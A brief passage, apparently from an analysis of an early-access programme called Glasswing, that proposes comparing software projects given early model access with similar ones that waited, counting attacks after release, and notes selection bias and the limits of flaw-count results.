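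A better test could compare programs whose maintainers got a model early with similar programs whose maintainers had to wait, counting successful attacks on each after the model's general release. Researchers would need to account for AI developers' tendency to give early access to important, well-run projects first. The public results from Glasswing are mostly counts of flaws found and fixed, so they can't show how many attacks early access prevented.
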